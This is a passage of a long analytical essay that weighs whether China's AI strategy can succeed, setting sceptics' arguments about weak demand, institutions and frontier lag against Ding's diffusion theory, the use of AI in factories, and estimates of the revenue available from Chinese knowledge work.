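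Industrial robots are a useful modern test because they mostly replace people. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500. China has many times more factory workers, so its lead per worker is much smaller. Even so, low wages have not stopped Chinese manufacturers from automating. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The federation expects labour shortages to keep demand growing.

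Allen's inequality suggests another explanation, because a cheaper machine can pay for itself where wages are lower. Chinese manufacturers now supply more than half of the robots installed in China. Cheap AI could spread through a low-wage economy for the same reason, though at some cost to its developers.

### Weak demand after deflation

In a January 2026 essay, Guo and Xu called deflation "fundamentally incompatible with any industrial revolution". Prices across China's economy had been falling for almost three years at the time, but deflation has since ended. The GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, rose by about 1.6% in the second quarter of 2026 after 12 negative quarters, according to Zhu (2026), *价格指数回正，中国经济现重要拐点*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

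The recovery in prices is weaker evidence of household demand than the headline figure implies. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported that consumer prices rose just 0.7% in the year to October. More expensive petrol added about 0.63 percentage points, while cheaper food pulled the total down. Factory-gate prices rose 5.7%, led by energy. The Straits Times' *China consumer inflation slows, factory prices show sign of peak* (2026) reported in July that sluggish consumer spending was making it hard for factories to pass on higher costs. Wen Bin, chief economist of China Minsheng Bank, told Yicai that weak domestic demand remained the main obstacle to a lasting recovery in prices.

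AI accounts for some of the rise. Data storage equipment cost consumers 45.4% more than a year earlier, and Xinhua attributed price rises in such hardware to strong AI demand. Higher prices benefit companies that sell memory chips, but they raise developers' costs and do not make ordinary employers more willing to buy AI services.

Guo and Xu's historical claim would have been too strong even if deflation had persisted. Prices in Britain, Germany and the United States fell for most of the period from the early 1870s to the mid-1890s, while steel, chemicals and electricity grew rapidly. Much of that deflation came from cheaper production, and deflation of that kind is less harmful than deflation caused by weak spending. The argument is stronger if it rests on weak spending, which has continued in China after deflation ended. Ji (2026), in *AI has boosted the US economy*, reports that one analyst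 doubts AI can rescue China's economy, which is still struggling with a property crisis.

Guo and Xu also argue that weak demand makes the models worse, because developers learn from how people use them. They compare ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users with 10 million to 150 million monthly users for each leading Chinese model. Those figures are about a year old, but the point about open weights still holds, because a developer learns little from customers who run its model on their own computers.

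### How far the Soviet comparison holds

Guo and Xu argue that a party that controls courts, banks and universities can direct enormous resources at one goal, but that a chain of breakthroughs needs independent courts, investors willing to take risks, and open debate. They see DeepSeek as a "shining star" similar to Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 but fell far behind in computers and electronics.

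Chenggang Xu worked out part of the theory behind this in the 1990s. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) starts from the problem that nobody knows in advance which research will succeed. A funder can back many projects and cut off the failures. Governments are often unwilling to end failing projects, a weakness economists call a soft budget constraint, so they have officials screen projects beforehand. The officials then reject some promising ideas and delay others.

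This theory fits DeepSeek badly because a hedge fund, not the state, funded the company. 01.AI changed its business when it had trouble making money, as one would expect of a company with a hard budget constraint. Many other Chinese organisations have also released large models, so DeepSeek is not an isolated case.

Private firms were outdoing state projects in Chinese computing long before that. According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Wan Runnan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped found the country's first private computer company in 1984. The company quickly overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters, and its first customers included government ministries and state-owned enterprises.

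Competition alone does not distinguish China from the Soviet Union, though. In *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, Harrison describes how Soviet engineers competed in the 1930s for state money to develop steam-powered aircraft engines. Officials had biased information and often kept budgets loose once they had sunk money into a project, though they sometimes tightened them. Unlike those engineers, Chinese developers must persuade not just officials but also private investors and customers, including foreign customers who can easily choose an American model.

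Popov (2020), in *A Myth of Soft Budget Constraints in Socialist Economies*, takes a less gloomy view of soft budgets, arguing that socialist governments subsidised selected firms and industries rather than rescuing every firm. He regards this as ordinary industrial policy, which succeeded in China and Vietnam but failed in the Soviet Union. Guo and Xu's worry about public debt and firms that never face failure is still reasonable for the chip industry, where the Chinese state plays a much larger role than it does in developing AI models.

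Their evidence on research talent is weaker. They note that major international AI awards almost never go to work done at Chinese institutions. But these awards often come many years after the work, so they are a poor measure of laboratories that have developed since 2023.

### Industrial revolutions without democracy

Guo and Xu write that "no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism". Even Britain fits this claim poorly, because only a small minority of British men could vote before 1832.

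Imperial Germany (1871–1918) is a more serious problem for Guo and Xu, who think that a chain of discoveries like the one behind synthetic dyes needs democratic institutions. Adult men elected Germany's national parliament, but the chancellor answered to the emperor. German companies still came to dominate synthetic dyes, which required one chemical discovery after another, and were among the world leaders in electrical equipment. Defenders of the claim could count Germany as partly democratic, but that would make the claim much weaker.

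Meiji Japan (1868–1912) was less democratic. A small group of statesmen held most of the power, and only about 1% of the population could vote in the first national election, in 1890. The government built model factories and later sold many of them to private owners. Japanese mills spun cotton with imported machines and cheap labour, and by the late 1890s the country exported more yarn than it imported. Japan was mostly catching up, so its history is stronger evidence that such a country can industrialise quickly than that it can lead.

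Both countries had private companies and enforceable contracts, so their histories are much stronger evidence against the claim that an industrial revolution requires democracy than against the claim that it requires capitalism. Neither had a ruling party with as much control over business as China's has. There have also been too few industrial revolutions to support a firm rule about which governments can have one.

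### Why leading is harder than keeping up

Most of the sceptical case is about whether China can lead. The officials Qian and Xu describe perform worst when a project has no precedent, which is normal at the frontier. When a country is following, its officials and investors can see what has already worked elsewhere, so they have to guess much less. Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* (2025), a translated Chinese essay, describes China's path as going "from 1 to 10, not 0 to 1", meaning that it develops inventions more than it originates them.

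A smaller market is also a bigger handicap for a leader than for a follower. On the invented growth rates in the earlier example, a developer one year behind spends a sixth as much as the leader. Suppose Chinese developers had a quarter of the American developers' revenue, the same ratio as between the two software markets, and spent the same share of it on new models. They could afford to follow about nine months behind. If their revenue fell to an eighth, the lag would grow to about 14 months. The calculation ignores outside investment, but it shows that a smaller market can lengthen the lag without making it grow indefinitely.

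Guo and Xu say that China "could fall permanently behind", but their reasons have little to do with wages or household spending. They note that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, and they expect American developers to stop sharing important breakthroughs. If secrecy denied followers the better methods that halve their costs each year in the example, followers with a quarter of the leaders' revenue could afford to stay about 15 months behind, rather than nine. The gap would keep widening only if Chinese developers' funds kept shrinking relative to those of American developers, or if the leaders' research kept speeding up in ways that followers could not copy.

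Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied past industrial revolutions, told The Wire China that a country's ability to spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy matters most. If Ding is right, China could lead the industrial revolution that follows from AI, contrary to the sceptics' view, even if they are correct that it will not build the best models.

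## The case that China's strategy can succeed

Most people who think China's AI strategy can work accept that American developers will probably keep building the best models, but doubt that the best models will decide who gains most from AI. They offer three arguments, any of which could be right without the others. Some expect the biggest gains to go to whichever country uses AI most widely. Others argue that China's factories are an unusually good place to use it, or that the profits will end up with companies selling robots, devices and networks.

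### Why the best user can overtake the inventor

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding sets out a theory about general-purpose technologies such as electricity. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) explains that these technologies keep improving for a long time and find uses in many industries, but that much of their benefit depends on other inventions and changes. Electricity, for example, did far more for factories once their owners had reorganised work around it. Such changes happen firm by firm over decades, so inventing the technology first gives a country only a small lead. The country that adopts it most widely becomes more productive in almost every sector.

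Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's rivals had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could put iron machinery to work in ordinary trades. This fits Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda's finding that English textile manufacturing grew most where mechanical skills were plentiful.

In the second industrial revolution, between 1870 and 1914, German companies led in chemicals, yet the American economy grew faster than Germany's or Britain's. Ding credits machine tools, which American firms adopted in almost every branch of industry and used to make interchangeable parts.

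The third case is Japan. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book, describes the fear in Washington in the 1980s that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. Japan never overtook the United States, which in Ding's account trained more software engineers and used computers in more industries.

Three cases are a small sample, and Guo and Xu's rule about democracy has the same weakness. AI may also favour the inventor more than earlier technologies did. An electric motor could not help design the next motor, whereas AI developers already use their models to build new ones. A leader might therefore pull away before followers had time to adopt its inventions.

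### Ding's doubts about China, and the reply

In 2024 Ding did not think China was meeting the main condition of his theory, even though the theory seems to favour China. He found an "AI implementation gap", meaning China was better at producing new models than at getting ordinary firms to use them. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, yet the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone reported that many industrial companies did not really use them. The models did badly on specialised industrial tasks, adapting them was expensive, and buyers had no good way to compare them.

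Ding found more reason for doubt in older technologies. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started using data-based predictions. Ding blames this partly on government policy. Censorship and rules about where companies must store data made foreign cloud services hard to use, and large state-owned enterprises worried about the security of outside data centres. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and many of its universities lacked the computing power to give students practical experience.

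Much of this evidence is now old. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but Chinese factories now install more than half of the world's new robots. He also wrote before DeepSeek's R1 model and the AI Plus directive.

Cheap open-weight models remove some of the obstacles he described. A state-owned enterprise that will not send its data to a cloud company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so low cloud adoption matters less than it did for earlier software. Adapting a model has also become easier. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, estimates in *Two Loops* (2026) that a developer can adapt a good open model to a particular task in days, while building one from scratch would take months.

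AI Plus gives local officials a reason to push adoption. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. The essay argues that Beijing's judgement about where AI's benefits will arise may be sincere and well founded. Luong, however, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

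The closest precedent, the Internet Plus plan of 2015, is discouraging. Sheehan traces the "plus" formula to that plan in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* Ding's figures on cloud computing and small firms come from 2018 and 2020, so Internet Plus had not closed the earlier gap after several years. The new campaign may do better because a small firm can now try a capable model for almost nothing.

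Neither AI Plus nor cheap models do much about the shortage of skilled people, which matters a great deal in Ding's theory. AI systems that write software may ease it, but factories still need people who know what to ask for. Capital Economics' *China's AI rollout could rival the US* expects that China could adopt AI faster than any other large country, but warns that productivity may not rise in proportion. In an early 2026 South China Morning Post interview, reposted in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. AI Plus has been running for a little over a year, which is too short a time to show whether he was right about China.

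### Factories as a market for AI

In *China's AI Applications Should Match Its Strengths*, Vincent Chan (2025) measures the market for AI by what each sector produces, whereas sceptics measure it by what a country pays its office workers. Chan, a strategist at the investment adviser Aletheia Capital (not the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan), assumes that a sector's output largely reflects how much it can spend on AI.

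In 2023, China's service sector produced about $10 trillion, just under half as much as America's. But China's secondary sector, which is mostly manufacturing and construction, produced 1.4 times as much as America's, and its farms produced 4.6 times as much. Vincent Chan concludes that AI in China will probably succeed first in industry and agriculture.

Output is only a rough guide to budgets, though. Most Chinese farms are tiny and their workers earn little, so by Allen's calculation few labour-saving machines would pay for themselves there. Manufacturing is a better prospect, partly because China is ageing. In 2020 it had about 18 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, and the United Nations projects almost 42 by 2040, close to Europe's 43. Vincent Chan thinks industrial robots will have to replace some workers in dangerous and repetitive jobs in industries such as mining,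 steel and electronics.

If workers become scarcer, their pay should rise, which would weaken Guo and Xu's argument that cheap labour suppresses the demand for automation. Chinese factory labour is already more expensive than the critics' label "labour-based" implies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that it costs more than twice as much as in Vietnam. Yet China's share of the world's laptop and tablet exports fell only from 69% to 67% between 2017 and 2023. The study attributes the small size of this decline to dense networks of suppliers, good logistics and plentiful engineers.

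These strengths could become more valuable as AI gets cheaper if manufacturing capacity (*K*) and machine reasoning (*A*) are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. In terms of output *Y*, they are complements when ∂²*Y*/∂*K*∂*A* is positive.

Suppose engineers charge $10,000 to design a new motor, and a prototype costs $1,000 to build and test in Shenzhen but $3,000 elsewhere. Each attempt then costs $11,000 in Shenzhen and $13,000 elsewhere, or about 18% more. If AI cuts the cost of the design to $10, an attempt costs $1,010 in Shenzhen and $3,010 elsewhere. The Shenzhen firm can now try almost three times as many motors as a firm elsewhere for the same money, even though the cost of building and testing a prototype hasn't changed in either place.

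Although the numbers are invented, China does have an advantage in manufacturing. The Shenzhen company DJI came to dominate civilian drones by using the city's suppliers to revise its designs quickly and cut costs. Goujon and colleagues also cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that building Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot without Chinese components would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that Beijing believes AI dominance will come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world.

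Owning something that complements AI is very profitable only if it is scarce, and many Chinese industries already have too many factories. If ten manufacturers use AI to make better motors, competition may pass most of the gain to their customers. Vincent Chan sees the same danger. China produces about a third of the world's manufactured goods but accounts for only 13% of global consumer spending, which helps explain its overcapacity and thin margins. He warns that without enough domestic demand, China's high-tech industries will struggle to sustain the profits they need, especially as other countries raise trade barriers. His case for industrial AI therefore depends partly on the household spending that sceptics say is missing.

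### Luong's two feedback loops

Using AI in factories could also improve the AI, according to Luong, who describes two feedback loops, one in software and one in the physical economy.

The software loop begins when a Chinese laboratory publishes an open-weight model. Other developers adapt it and publish their own versions. By the end of 2025 they had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Rival laboratories also build on one another's work without paying for the first and most expensive stage of training. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train a smaller model based on Qwen. The improved models attract more users, some of whom publish further versions.

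The physical loop begins when a factory adapts one of these models to a narrow job, such as spotting faulty parts. Cameras on the production line record what the model catches and misses. Engineers use those records to retrain it, and the better model can take on harder jobs, which produce richer data. In one Guangdong factory, AI inspection using such cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year.

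Small models connect the two loops. The software loop produces more and more of them, and factories use them. Luong cites a paper in which researchers at Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in AI agents' work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models also run on modest chips. Luong therefore concludes that American export controls, which target the chips for training frontier models, may not affect China's more durable advantage.

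There is plenty of evidence for the software loop, at least in downloads and derivatives, but much less for the physical loop. The Guangdong factory's saving is about $140,000, the same as a single small compute voucher. Its data improve its own inspection model but won't help Alibaba's next Qwen unless the factory shares them. It has little reason to do so if its competitors use Qwen too. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, complained in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

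The government is trying to fix this. It has set up a National Data Administration and lets companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets, which should make them more willing to collect and trade it. If the policy works, it is most likely to improve models for robots and machinery, because developers cannot gather records of physical work from the internet as they do text. Data such as pictures of faulty parts seems less likely to help a general-purpose model write software or check a contract.

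### Where the profits could settle

If many developers offer similar models, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Goujon and colleagues see signs of this. Companies can switch models much more easily than they can replace hardware. Many already use several, with expensive American models for difficult work and cheap Chinese ones for routine tasks. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while its use of AI grew rapidly, partly by making Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers.

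The profit may then move to other parts of the AI industry, where companies sell products that need a model. Goujon and colleagues divide the industry into eight layers and use market shares to score each side from 0 to 4. Their group of American allies includes the other large rich democracies, the rest of the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Layer | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
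| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Communications networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China outscores the United States in five of the eight layers, but it outscores the United States and its allies combined in only energy and two other layers, and ties with them on models. Goujon and colleagues think China is the only country that could become largely self-sufficient across all eight. The models score reflects how many people use the models as well as how good they are, so a tie does not mean that Chinese models are equally capable. The semiconductor score averages equipment, materials and manufacturing, but leaves out chip design, where Nvidia makes its money.

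A high market share does not guarantee high profits. Apart from models, China scores highest in refining minerals and assembling devices, which are often low-margin businesses, while American companies dominate some of the most lucrative layers. In business software, 37 American companies each have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and no Chinese company does. Goujon and colleagues see an opening for China even here, because AI that writes software lets firms replace subscriptions with their own tools. Chinese firms already tend to build software in-house, which looks like a weakness to software vendors but could become an advantage for the firms themselves.

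Robots and networks could also become more profitable as AI makes them more useful, but China would need to sell them abroad. Goujon and colleagues describe two scenarios for 2035. In one, the United States and its allies agree on security standards that keep Chinese equipment out of their networks, leaving China with more factory capacity than it can use. In the other, the allies quarrel, and Chinese companies build most of the next generation of mobile networks in poorer countries, which then buy Chinese devices and AI services too. Some Chinese strategists also see foreign markets as decisive. Di's *China's AI Strategy* urges China to win over third countries with open-source technology and low prices.

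Companies could fund frontier models with profits from their other businesses. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, and Meituan, which delivers food, both develop their own language models. They can treat a model as a cost of selling something else, much as Google paid for AI research with advertising revenue. This weakens the sceptics' premise that customers must eventually pay for frontier models, since phone sales could cover the cost. Google can do the same with much more money, so this doesn't give Chinese companies an edge over it.

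### Pursuing the frontier and wide use together

*Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (Enodo Economics, 2026) argues that the United States is betting on frontier AI, while China is pursuing the frontier too but betting more on many small improvements in factories, logistics and clinics, which could add up to an industrial advantage. *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain it* (2026), by Enodo's founder Diana Choyleva, argues that China is showing it can both advance frontier AI and spread AI through its economy, and that for the rest of Asia this may matter more than who has the smartest model.

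Recent Chinese models support the claim. When Goujon and colleagues published their study in August 2026, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked third on a combined score from ten tests, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The two efforts also help each other, because developers can use a strong large model to train the small ones that factories use.

Wide use of AI and frontier training compete for chips, however, because a chip running a model for a factory cannot also train one for a laboratory. Goujon and colleagues expect that spreading AI agents through the economy will require a massive expansion of data centres, because long tasks with many steps need far more computing than a small model on a camera. Choyleva replies that China is learning to make its own chip-making tools. According to reports in late July 2026, a state-backed firm in Shanghai had begun making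 the country's first advanced deep-ultraviolet chip-printing machines. These are a generation behind the best, and nobody has yet shown that they work reliably at commercial scale. If they do, they could make many of the ordinary chips that wide use of AI depends on, though they would help much less with training frontier models.

### Where a model some months old would do

Under Ding's theory, a country rarely needs the newest model, because firms take years to reorganise around a technology and a delay of a few months makes little difference over that time. Most industrial uses don't need the newest model either. A model that inspects car doors needs good pictures of car doors far more than it needs frontier reasoning ability, and once it works, the factory may not replace it for years.

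Robots are a more complicated case. Vincent Chan says a robot able to replace workers on a large scale must think to some degree, copy human movements accurately and run for perhaps eight hours on one charge. Better batteries and motors would meet many of these requirements, and the AI such a robot needs may come more from robotics research than from the best chatbot. Designing new materials or drugs is different, because a stronger model might find something a weaker one would miss.

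Frontier models matter to profits mainly in business services. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that the most advanced abilities may matter less in consumer products but are essential for companies, because a more intelligent model makes their staff more productive. A phone maker can therefore manage with an older model, while a company selling AI agents to banks or software firms may lose its best customers to a competitor with a better one.

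A delay of months could do the most damage in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, calls the result "one-way transparency", in which Americans can see the weaknesses in Chinese systems but China cannot see those in American systems. Connecting factories, ports and hospitals to AI gives attackers more targets, so the more China's strategy of wide use succeeds, the more it will need models close to the frontier to defend those systems.

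## How much knowledge work China has, and what it is worth to AI companies

China's economy looks labour-based by employment, but much less so by output. Services produced 56% of output in 2023, industry and construction 37%, and agriculture 7%, according to BOFIT's *China's structural transition continues; service sector takes on greater importance* (2025), a Bank of Finland summary of the 2023 economic census. Manufacturing employed about 123 million people, including those in small self-employed businesses, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024). That is about 16% of China's 751 million workers. Wholesale and retail trade employed more, at 135 million.

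According to *China's economic shift may hinge on what migrant workers do next* (Fan, 2026), farms still employed 22% of the workforce in 2025, although a farm worker produced only about a third as much as the average worker. China also had 301 million rural migrant workers, who are registered in the countryside but hold non-farm jobs. About 83% of them worked in construction, manufacturing or labour-intensive services such as shops, delivery and hotels. Over the past decade, construction lost 17 million migrant workers and manufacturing lost 1.4 million, while labour-intensive services took on more. The critics are therefore right that most Chinese workers do physical or face-to-face work, but a shrinking number do it in factories or on building sites.

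### Most new service jobs are not office jobs

*China's Services Transformation and the Local Services Trap* (Dinh, 2026) divides Chinese services into three groups, using OECD data in which services were 50% of output in 2022.

| Services | Examples | Share of jobs, 2022 | Share of output, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Software, telecommunications, research, professional and business services | 8.4% | 8.6% |
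| Enabling | Transport, storage, finance, insurance | 5.1% | 11.2% |
| Local | Shops, restaurants, property, schools, hospitals, public administration | 34.8% | 30.3% |

Local services created most of the new jobs between 2012 and 2022. Knowledge services grew quickly at first, from 4.5% of jobs in 2012 to 7.7% in 2017, but added less than one percentage point in the next five years. *From rapid growth to slowdown* (Fan and Castañeda-Navarrete, 2025) gives an older, often-cited figure of 8.3% for 2017, which counts finance as knowledge-intensive. Adding finance to Dinh's group of industries gives 9.1% for 2017 and 10.1% for 2022, so the share is still growing slowly.

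Knowledge services account for almost the same share of China's output as of its jobs, so their average worker produces about as much as the average Chinese worker. That is surprisingly little for a group that includes programmers and scientists. One reason is that business services also include security guards, cleaners and agency staff. Another is that Chinese programmers produce far less per head, in money terms, than European ones.

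Dinh also finds that Chinese computer services supply relatively little to other industries. On an index where 1 is the average for all sectors, they scored 0.55 in 2022, down from 0.71 in 2012, while American computer services scored 1.23. Much of the Chinese industry works on consumer platforms for shopping, food delivery and payments. Some platform owners, such as Alibaba and Meituan, build their own language models, so an independent AI developer may struggle to sell to some of the country's largest employers of programmers.

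Dinh blames the slow growth of knowledge services partly on a shortage of skills, while jasmi.news describes a surplus of young graduates. Both could be right, because a laid-off garment worker cannot easily become a programmer and a new graduate may lack the experience employers want. Pay at larger companies fits this explanation. It rose 5.0% in 2025 for professional and technical staff but only 1.9% for office staff, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*.

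In *Tertiarization Like China*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about services because they find that productivity grew faster there than in industry, which should eventually help service workers earn more. But they measure output relative to workers and capital combined, while Dinh measures output per worker. They acknowledge that industry would rank ahead of services if they ignored capital. Output per worker is the better measure for an AI company because it limits how much employers can pay their staff, and therefore how much they can save by automating some of the work.

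### From pay to potential revenue

A rough formula for what AI companies could earn from knowledge work is:

potential AI revenue = knowledge workers × average pay × share of tasks AI can do × share of the saving the AI seller keeps

The first two terms together give the total pay for knowledge work. For example, suppose an analyst earns $100,000, AI can do 30% of the work, and the seller keeps 20% of the saving. The AI does work that used to cost the employer $30,000, and the employer pays the seller $6,000 for it.

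The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives US employment and pay by occupation. Six of its occupational groups are clearly knowledge work: management, business and finance, computing and mathematics, architecture and engineering, science, and law. The Chinese census counts workers by sector instead, so the closest match is everyone in software and information services, finance, research and technical services, and leasing and business services.

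China reports average pay separately for private companies and for other employers, such as state-owned and foreign firms. The Chinese pay figure below is calculated as if half of each sector's workers were in each group. Yuan are converted at 7.2 to the dollar, roughly the 2025 average rate implied by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué on the National Economy and Social Development of Beijing*.

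| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | 32.3 million | 91.4 million |
| Average pay | $119,200 | $17,800 |
| Knowledge-work pay bill | $3.85 trillion | $1.62 trillion |
| Share of tasks AI can do (assumed) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the saving the seller keeps (assumed) | 20% | 20% |
| Potential AI revenue per year | $231 billion | $97 billion |

By this count, China has almost three times as many knowledge workers as the United States, but each earns about 15% as much on average, so their total pay is 42% of the American total. The two assumed shares are the same for both countries, so they affect the dollar amounts but not the 42%.

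The 42% is approximate, mainly because sectors and occupations do not match well. Leasing and business services pay less on average than manufacturing, which suggests that many of their 44 million workers do not do well-paid office work. Without that sector, China's pay bill falls to 28% of the American one. But the Chinese count also leaves out engineers and accountants who work for manufacturers. If a tenth of manufacturing workers were such staff, and earned the official average for professionals at larger manufacturers, they would add about $260 billion and raise the 42% to 49%.

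Another difference is that the Chinese count includes clerks in the four sectors, while the American count includes none. Office and administrative support makes up 11.4% of American jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. These workers earned $47,940 on average in 2023, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2024). Adding them to the American count lowers China's figure to 35%. Adding education and health care to both counts makes little difference and gives 41%.

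A reasonable range is therefore a quarter to a half. Chinese pay is unlikely to be much higher than the table assumes, because workers in professional services produced only about $19,100 each in 2022, and those in programming and information services about $21,200, according to Dinh's calculations.

### Why pay matters more than headcount

Changing one Chinese value at a time, while leaving the American ones alone, shows where the gap comes from.

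| Change to the Chinese figures | Potential AI revenue in China | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | $97 billion | 42% |
| As many knowledge workers as the United States | $34 billion | 15% |
| American pay | $654 billion | 283% |
| AI can do 20% of tasks instead of 30% | $65 billion | 28% |
| Sellers keep 10% of the saving instead of 20% | $49 billion | 21% |

China has more knowledge workers than America but spends less on their pay in total because average pay is lower, as Jun Xu's argument about white-collar labour costs would predict. For China's total to match America's with the same number of Chinese workers, their average pay would have to rise by a factor of about 2.4, to roughly $42,000. At 4.3% a year, the rate at which pay outside private companies grew in 2025, that would take about 20 years even if American pay did not grow.

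Statisticians measure pay, but the share of the saving that sellers keep is much harder to know, and it could easily differ between the countries. If competition between similar open-weight models left Chinese sellers with only 5% of the saving, they would earn $24 billion.

Sales of conventional software give a hint of what AI companies could earn in China. Ngai and Leung put China's software market at about a quarter of America's, well below the 42% that knowledge workers' pay alone would suggest. For each dollar of that pay, Chinese software companies earn about three-fifths as much as American ones. If the same were true of AI, potential revenue in China would be about $58 billion, or a quarter of the American figure. AI companies might earn more than that, since firms that write their own software may still buy models, or less if price wars continue.

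Under the invented growth rates used earlier, domestic revenue at a quarter of the American level would pay for models about nine months behind the frontier. At 42%, they would be about six months behind.

### Chips at world prices, engineers at local ones

The comparison also depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. At market exchange rates, China's output per person was about $12,800 in 2023. Fan and Castañeda-Navarrete give $23,332 at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. At that rate, China's knowledge-work pay bill would be about $3 trillion, or 77% of the American one, and most of the gap would disappear.

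Purchasing power parity is the right conversion for comparing living standards, because a Chinese accountant pays Chinese prices for rent and meals, but it is a poor guide to what an AI developer can buy. Chip makers sell in a world market, so a developer in Hangzhou needs about as many dollars for an imported chip as one in California, if export controls allow the sale. Developers do, however, pay local prices for engineers, electricity and buildings.

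Suppose an American developer spends $70 of every $100 on chips and other equipment sold at world prices, and $30 on engineers, electricity and buildings. If engineers, electricity and buildings cost half as much in China, a Chinese developer could run the same project for $85. China's $97 billion would then buy what $115 billion buys in the United States, which is half of the American total instead of 42%. These proportions are invented, but the correction will be small for any developer that spends most of its money on chips. Market exchange rates are therefore more accurate for AI, even though they make Chinese workers look poorer than they are.

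The conversion would matter more if Chinese developers could buy Chinese-made chips priced in yuan, provided those chips did as much computing for the money as imported ones. A stronger yuan would also help. At 6.5 to the dollar, China's wage bill would be worth about 11% more in dollars with pay in yuan unchanged, and the same subscription fees would buy more imported chips.

### What occupational exposure does and does not measure

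The table assumes that AI can do 30% of knowledge workers' tasks in both countries. Economists study this part of the formula by estimating occupational exposure, or how much of a job AI could do or speed up. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) adapted a method that Eloundou and colleagues had used in the United States earlier that year. The researchers gave official descriptions of Chinese occupations to GPT-4 and two Chinese language models. Each model rated whether a worker with access to a language model could do the job in half the time without losing quality. Because the answers varied, the researchers ran each model eight times on every occupation and averaged the scores. These scores agreed moderately well with human experts' ratings of broader occupational groups, with a correlation of 0.65.

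The pattern in China resembled the American one. Well-paid, educated office workers had the most exposure. Among industries, education and health care scored high, while farming, mining, construction and manufacturing scored low. This supports the claim that language models can do a smaller share of all the work in China than in a richer economy, but it does not mean they can do less of a Chinese accountant's job than an American accountant's.

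The same researchers still concluded that China's labour market makes the disruption from AI worse. In a database of more than 800 million online job openings from 2017 to 2022, occupations more exposed to AI had more vacancies, and their share of vacancies was growing faster. That result probably reflects online recruitment more than the whole workforce, since farms and building sites are less likely to advertise on job websites. The researchers acknowledge that they had no representative data on Chinese hiring to check it against.

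The Chinese and American scores are not directly comparable. Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks, while the Chinese researchers had to rate whole occupations because China's official job dictionary does not split them into tasks. Neither study can show whether the right number is 30% in one country and 20% in the other. Both also date from 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now.

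If exposure rises with pay, as it seems to in both countries, then multiplying average exposure by average pay gives too low an estimate of potential revenue. For example, if AI can do 10% of the job of a worker who earns $10,000 and half the job of one who earns $30,000, its average exposure is 30%. But the work it can do accounts for $16,000 of their $40,000 combined pay, or 40%.

A high exposure score does not mean that anyone will buy AI. Chinese schools score high, but a school that keeps all its teachers on full pay saves nothing on wages, even if AI helps them prepare lessons faster. The same is true of a state-owned enterprise that wants to keep its staff. Exposure scores also ignore wages, so an accountant in Chengdu and one in Chicago may have the same score.

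### Work that the pay bill leaves out

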